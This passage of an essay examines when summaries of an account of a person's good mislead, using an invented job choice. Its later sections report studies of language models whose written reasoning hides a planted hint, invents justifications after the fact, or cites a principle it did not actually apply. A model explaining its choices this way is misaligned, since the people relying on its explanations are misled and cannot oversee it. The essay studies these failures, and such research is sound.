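None of the studies starts from a complete account of what is good for a person. The closest substitute is a record of the person's choices, which can be mistaken. Someone may pick the longer of two chatbot answers because its length impresses them, then regret having to read it. A list that reproduced this choice would be scored as correct even if the choice was a mistake.

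If we asked a language model to write a complete account and then tested summaries of it, the model's verdicts might not follow from that account. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values that five small models favoured when choosing between actions in everyday dilemmas with the values they put first in long written arguments. The two rankings were only weakly correlated. Training the models to follow human preferences or instructions made them somewhat more consistent. Larger recent models may do better, and the order of arguments in an essay is only a rough guide to their importance. Still, an experimenter who used such an essay as the full account would have to check whether the model's verdicts agreed with it.

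It would be safer to invent a person and fix the weights, as the table for Ines does. Researchers could give different groups of readers different summaries of the same table and then ask them to do three things:

1. rank her three jobs;
2. say which reasons decided the ranking, and roughly how much each one counted;
3. rank the jobs again after learning that her father is moving abroad, or that the teaching post includes night duties.

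Each task tests one of the standards. Readers of the sleep-only summary should do well on the first task and badly on the second, and they should go wrong on the third when her father moves. Another group needs to see only a description of the three jobs, because some people will guess the right order without a summary. If one summary led 60 per cent of readers to the right ranking and another led 70 per cent, the researchers would need a large but reasonable sample of about 350 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

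Strangers have no stake in Ines's life, and they won't bring mistaken ideas about what she wants, as she might. They are therefore good for finding out what a text conveys, but a poor guide to what she would do with it. The invented account would also be short enough for everyone to read in full, so the researchers could compare people who saw the summary with people who saw the whole table, which Hsu and Tan couldn't do with ten restaurant reviews. But the experiment wouldn't test accounts long enough to need a summary.

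## Whether the person can recognise a misleading summary

Unlike the researchers in such an experiment, Ines can't compare her summary with the full account. She has only the summary, what she already knows about herself, and perhaps a chance to ask questions.

### The checks she can make

If her summary gives only a verdict, she can check it by asking somebody else. Suppose each of two advisers names a wrong job one time in ten, and is equally likely to name either of the two wrong ones. If they make their mistakes independently and both say "teaching", the chance that they are both wrong is about 0.6 per cent. But if both rely on the same language model, they will make the same mistakes, and the chance is still 10 per cent.

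A second adviser who works out his own account can check the summary's verdict, but he can't tell whether the summary is faithful to the first adviser's account. Lonnie's summary told him to drink water only because his adviser had made a slip, yet any competent doctor would have agreed with it. Somebody would have to read the first adviser's account to catch the slip.

Ines can also wait to see how things turn out, but by then she will have made her choice, and she will never see how the other jobs would have gone. A good choice can also turn out badly. If her father is equally likely to get worse or recover, teaching is the best choice in advance, but if he recovers, she would have been two points better off abroad, so good advice would look like a mistake half the time.

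Her later satisfaction may not settle the matter either. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines people who try a machine that produces bliss and come to regard time in it as the highest good. Someone who cares about other things now would say the same after trying it. It is unclear whether the machine would have shown him something he was missing or given him an addiction he endorses.

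If the summary gives reasons, Ines can ask whether she cares about them. The sleep-only summary passes this check, because she does care about sleep. She would do better to list what matters to her before reading the summary and then look for what is missing. Her father would be on the list, so she would notice that the summary left him out. The list can't reveal a reason she is unaware of, and she may reject a true reason, as people sometimes do when they edit profiles of their own preferences.

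She can check a claim about what would change the verdict by changing a fact and asking again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this method systematically to language models. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number, giving the range as 2 to 9 when the result could be as high as 11. The labels "max" and "min" in the code were one possible cause. When the researchers' program changed them to "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

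Ines could ask an AI adviser to suppose that her father is moving near the research post, and check whether its verdict changes the way her summary led her to expect. But she will test only the facts she thinks of. Karvonen and colleagues' program runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each behaviour, and they still expect many of the resulting explanations to be partly wrong or miss important causes.

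She also needs honest answers, because an adviser determined to make her a teacher could invent answers that fit his summary. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk has a similar worry about governments that use algorithms to make decisions. Pamuk argues that telling people what would have changed a decision promises to empower them but creates a problematic dependence.

### Picking the most persuasive summary

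Countless texts would give Ines the ranking "C, then B, then A", so her adviser can choose whichever is most likely to convince her. After the ranking, he might write:

> As a teacher you would have time for your father, sleep better and keep up with your friends. The research post offers far less of all three.

Everything in the text is true, and teaching does lead research by 8 points on the three reasons it includes. But it leaves out work and money, where research leads by 7 points, so Ines would think that an extremely close choice was easy. The text breaks the rule that any reasons an adviser gives must not mislead, but she couldn't tell that from reading it. The adviser could have written an equally true and one-sided case for the research post.

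Unless Ines already has good grounds to trust her adviser, she can't treat her conviction after reading a persuasive text as evidence, because a skilled writer could have made her feel just as sure about a different job. If she does have those grounds, someone who cares only about the verdict can fairly reply that the text does no harm, since it would get her to the better job when she might otherwise stay in nursing.

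Carlsmith considers a test of this kind, which he discussed with Carl Shulman, where a method of persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. He doesn't think the test is decisive. People become attached to the town they grow up in, for instance, and would have loved a different one just as much.

The adviser could limit his own freedom by choosing a format before he works out the account. He might promise to give the two strongest reasons for the best option, the two strongest for the runner-up, and the size of the gap between them. But it matters who chooses the format, because Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gets extra convictions even though the judge knows how he designed the investigation. Ines can protect herself more easily by asking for the best case for the research post.

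The verdict-preserving standard leaves an author the most room for this kind of selection. A reason-preserving summary would have to mention her work, though the adviser could still choose the order, the wording and, to some extent, which reasons count as "main". The revision-preserving standard would exclude the persuasive text above. If Ines thought teaching was 8 points ahead, learning about night duties, which take off 3 points, wouldn't change her mind, although on the full account it should.

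### Reasons she has no concepts for

Galaxy Joe, Carlsmith's idealised self, can't explain to a human what the mirror-like machines in his favourite world are computing. Carlsmith labels it "incomprehensible galaxy Joe concept #4". Galaxy Joe compares it to happiness and to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is "no". He also warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be "a mistake of truly ridiculous severity".

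A summary could easily preserve this verdict and convey that the gap is enormous. But Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe sees something precious that Carlsmith can't, or has gone badly wrong.

Whether the analogy preserves a reason depends on what a listener could correctly conclude from it. Most people who heard that a world contained something like happiness would assume that somebody there was enjoying it, but apparently nobody is. A listener could learn from the analogy that the unknown thing counts heavily in the world's favour, but not what it is, so a summary that relied on the analogy wouldn't preserve the reason.

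An ordinary analogy can preserve a reason if it is likely to lead the person to true conclusions and the adviser warns her about any false ones it suggests. Suppose Ines has never taught, and her adviser tells her that a good lesson feels like a night shift on which every patient is improving. She could conclude that teaching would sometimes make her feel useful, but that she shouldn't expect it every day. She could also ask where the comparison fails, and perhaps learn that pupils are less grateful than patients, or she could spend a day at the school.

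Human experts also have reasons that they can't fully explain. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* gives the example of a skilled paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby needs immediate attention, from an intuitive combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact. The parents understand why a seriously ill baby needs treatment, but they can't follow how the doctor knows that their baby is ill. A summary can leave out the doctor's evidence and still preserve the reason for treatment. Galaxy Joe's case is harder because his listener can't grasp either his evidence or what he values.

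Sometimes an adviser can teach the missing concept. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how a friend taught him to appreciate the thrill of live jazz improvisation. He notes that an outsider often can't see the value of an activity without long immersion in it. A summary could therefore recommend trying something for a while. That wouldn't work for galaxy Joe's concepts, since Carlsmith would have to become galaxy Joe to understand them, and he is unsure whether to trust that transformation.

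This difficulty counts mainly against the reason-preserving standard. The adviser can still give the verdict, and he can say what would change it if he can describe the relevant facts in familiar terms. Someone who has no idea what the mirrors are computing can use the exception "Choose the puppies if the mirrors turn out to be unstable."

### Reasons that did not produce the verdict

An AI adviser might reach a verdict in one way and explain it in another. Nobody can observe its reasoning directly, so researchers have to use indirect tests. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests can give different results for different models and tasks.

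One recent experiment is close to Ines's case. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) invented characters who each gave fixed weights to five features of a product. Gregor Samsa, for example, might give one weight to a washing machine's price and another to its noise. They trained language models to choose as each character would, without telling them the weights, and then asked the models to report the weights.

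The researchers used a model's choices to estimate the weights it was using. Partway through training, the choices of a 32-billion-parameter model fitted the intended weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the ones it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but by the end their reported weights were negatively correlated with the ones they were using.

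Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models, selected for a sharp contrast. Both models in each pair chose well, with a correlation of at least 0.9, but one model's reported weights closely matched its choices (above 0.9) and the other's hardly did (below 0.3). Someone who checked only the verdicts would have found no important difference between the two.

In a larger group of experiments, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In one case reviewed in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a trigonometry problem came with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards to find an intermediate value, 0.8, that would give 4. To a reader, the written reasoning would look like a calculation leading to the answer.

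Models often don't mention such hints. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, disclosed using a hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who tested twelve openly available models and found rates of faithful reasoning from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models do better than others but are far from perfect.

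Even when a model's written reasoning mentions a hint, the mention may not explain much. In an experiment in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model gave the answer suggested by a planted hint 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent without the hint. When the hint was present, usually no step in the written reasoning made a real difference to the answer, not even a step that mentioned the hint.

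Ines could easily give an AI adviser a hint by accident. If she opens by saying she has always fancied teaching, the adviser might agree with her and then cite her sleep as the reason. She could test for this by asking again in a new conversation, either without revealing her preference or while claiming to prefer research.

There is more encouraging evidence from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Like Hong and Roth, they compared predictions of a model's answers made with and without its explanations. Their measure is

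(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

A predictor that is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30 per cent. Scores across 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so explanations improved prediction in every case, but by less than half of the possible amount.

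Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded like a reason, but it would have favoured staying on course both times. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this, with an average score of 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for predicting diabetes. That is worrying for advice about how to live, although Ines's question isn't a moral one.

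Mayne and colleagues also replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell only slightly, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. The drop was consistent across the five families of models they compared, and they take it as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from having any sensible explanation of the answer. So an explanation may help Ines predict her adviser's next verdict without giving the real reason for the last one.

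Training can make a model's account of its own choices more accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), training GPT-4o to report the weights it used in making choices raised the correlation between reported and actual weights from 0.46 to 0.71, even for choices it had not been trained to make. In one puzzle in *CRoS* (2026), a hint led seven versions of a model to give up a correct answer. Most invented a justification for the new answer, but the version trained by the paper's method acknowledged the hint.

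Researchers can also look inside a model. Atkinson and colleagues compared a model's internal processes when it made choices with those when it reported its weights. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. They present this as a proof of concept in a narrow setting. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools for reading the internal states of more ordinary models, and none helped an AI agent predict whether changing a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Ines is also unlikely to have access to her adviser's internal states.

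Misreported reasons count against a summary that relies on reasons. They also count against a revision-preserving summary if Ines has to use those reasons to work out how to respond to news. A bare verdict such as "C" makes no claim about what produced it, but it could still be unfaithful if it doesn't follow from the adviser's own detailed account, which Nair and Wang's results suggest can happen. Ines would then have no stated reasons to make her suspicious.

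### When the summary replaces her own values

Besides misleading Ines when she reads it, a summary could change how she thinks about her life afterwards. Nguyen calls this *value capture*, and says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) that "the simplified version takes over." It happens when someone whose values are rich, subtle or still developing encounters a simplified statement of them, which comes to dominate her decisions without being adjusted to her circumstances.

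One of Nguyen's examples is a couple who went on a long European holiday with a relative of his. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the daily goals on their fitness trackers. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship, but the step count was clearer than anything else they cared about.

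People can also keep describing their values as before but apply the simplified version, which Nguyen calls *application capture*. An academic may still say he cares about truth and wisdom but judge each of his articles by its citation count. Ines might say she wants to be close to her father but judge their closeness by how often she visits.

Value capture would weaken one of her few checks on the summary. Suppose she follows the sleep-only summary, becomes a teacher, and finds the work completely dull. Teaching's score for absorbing work falls from 3 to 0, which lowers its total to 10 and makes it the worst of the three jobs. But if she has come to judge her life by her sleep, she will conclude that the advice was excellent.

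Nguyen draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram to explain what she would lose. Millgram thinks people try out goals and learn from how it feels to live by them. Interest and enjoyment suggest that a goal suits them, while boredom suggests that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the grades of difficulty and was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to move with as much control as he could, and he came home feeling restored. If he had treated the grades as the whole point, he would have concluded only that he was bad at climbing.

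A warning that a summary is incomplete may not stop it from misleading people. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Nguyen, citing the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, reports that governments largely ignored the report and became intensely interested in moving up the ranking, though no concrete rewards depended on it.

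Nguyen's main argument applies less strongly to Ines than to people who follow institutional metrics. He objects to values that institutions standardise to measure large numbers of people in the same way. Ines's summary comes from an account of her own good, so it should fit her much better than a step count would. Nguyen also doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since simple goals can be efficient and motivating. But even a summary made for her is cruder than the account and doesn't change as she does.

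He doesn't object to using a simple measure as long as the person remains in control of it. Someone can aim for a number of steps each day and check every few months whether she feels better. The adviser could encourage this by adding a question that doesn't use the summary's terms, such as "After a year, are you bored?"

All three standards are open to this problem. A bare ranking can capture people's values. Nguyen thinks this happened when an American magazine began to rank law schools, and students who had thought about which kind of legal career they wanted began simply to aim for the highest-ranked school. A summary's main reasons can become targets too, just as steps can. A revision-preserving summary at least reminds Ines that the verdict could change, but she might watch only for the exceptions it lists. It also doesn't have to cover what she may come to care about, which boredom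 often reveals.

### When having to explain changes the advice

Asking for reasons can affect the adviser as well as the reader. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that experts who have to justify themselves in public may invent reasons. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen develops her argument and describes three effects he calls deception, limitation and guidance.

- *Deception.* The expert acts on his real reasons and gives the public different ones.
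- *Limitation.* He does only what he can justify in terms that outsiders understand.
- *Guidance.* He starts to prefer those publicly acceptable reasons in his own thinking.

For example, members of the US Congress once criticised the National Endowment for the Arts because plays it had funded sold few tickets. Endowment officials could have replied that the plays were daring or brilliant, but judging whether that is true takes expertise, while anyone can understand ticket sales. Under limitation, officials would fund only plays with reasonable sales and choose among those on artistic merit, whereas under guidance they would choose plays for their sales.

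Suppose Ines's adviser can easily explain his scores for her father, her work and her pay, but his scores for sleep and friends depend on a sense of her character that he can't put into words. If he has to justify every score to her, he may leave those two out. Nursing then scores 9, research 11 and teaching 8. Teaching has gone from the best option to the worst, even though the adviser can explain all the scores he used.

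If he now writes "B, then A, then C" and gives those three reasons, his summary is faithful to his revised account. Comparing the two would not reveal a problem, because the need to explain has damaged the account itself. This counts against requiring him to give reasons or to explain how new facts would change the verdict, since giving only a verdict would not put this pressure on him.

It may still make sense for Ines to ask for reasons. Nguyen thinks people need both trust and transparency, and that each has drawbacks. Close scrutiny is most useful when the expert is likely to be biased and the people checking him are careful and well informed. It does the most harm when careless or poorly informed people check an expert who is skilled and well-meaning. If Ines trusts her adviser, she can accept it when he says "Part of this is a judgement I can't explain", and he would then be under less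 pressure to leave that part out.

She could also ask another expert to check the summary. Nguyen describes how a philosophy department might send its students' essays to a philosopher elsewhere for assessment. Similarly, a second adviser could compare Ines's summary with the detailed account. He might understand reasons that she can't, and the comparison would test whether the summary is faithful, which asking for his own verdict would not. This helps only if she trusts advisers in general. Nguyen points out that a politician who suspects all philosophy is worthless won't be reassured by a second philosopher's opinion.
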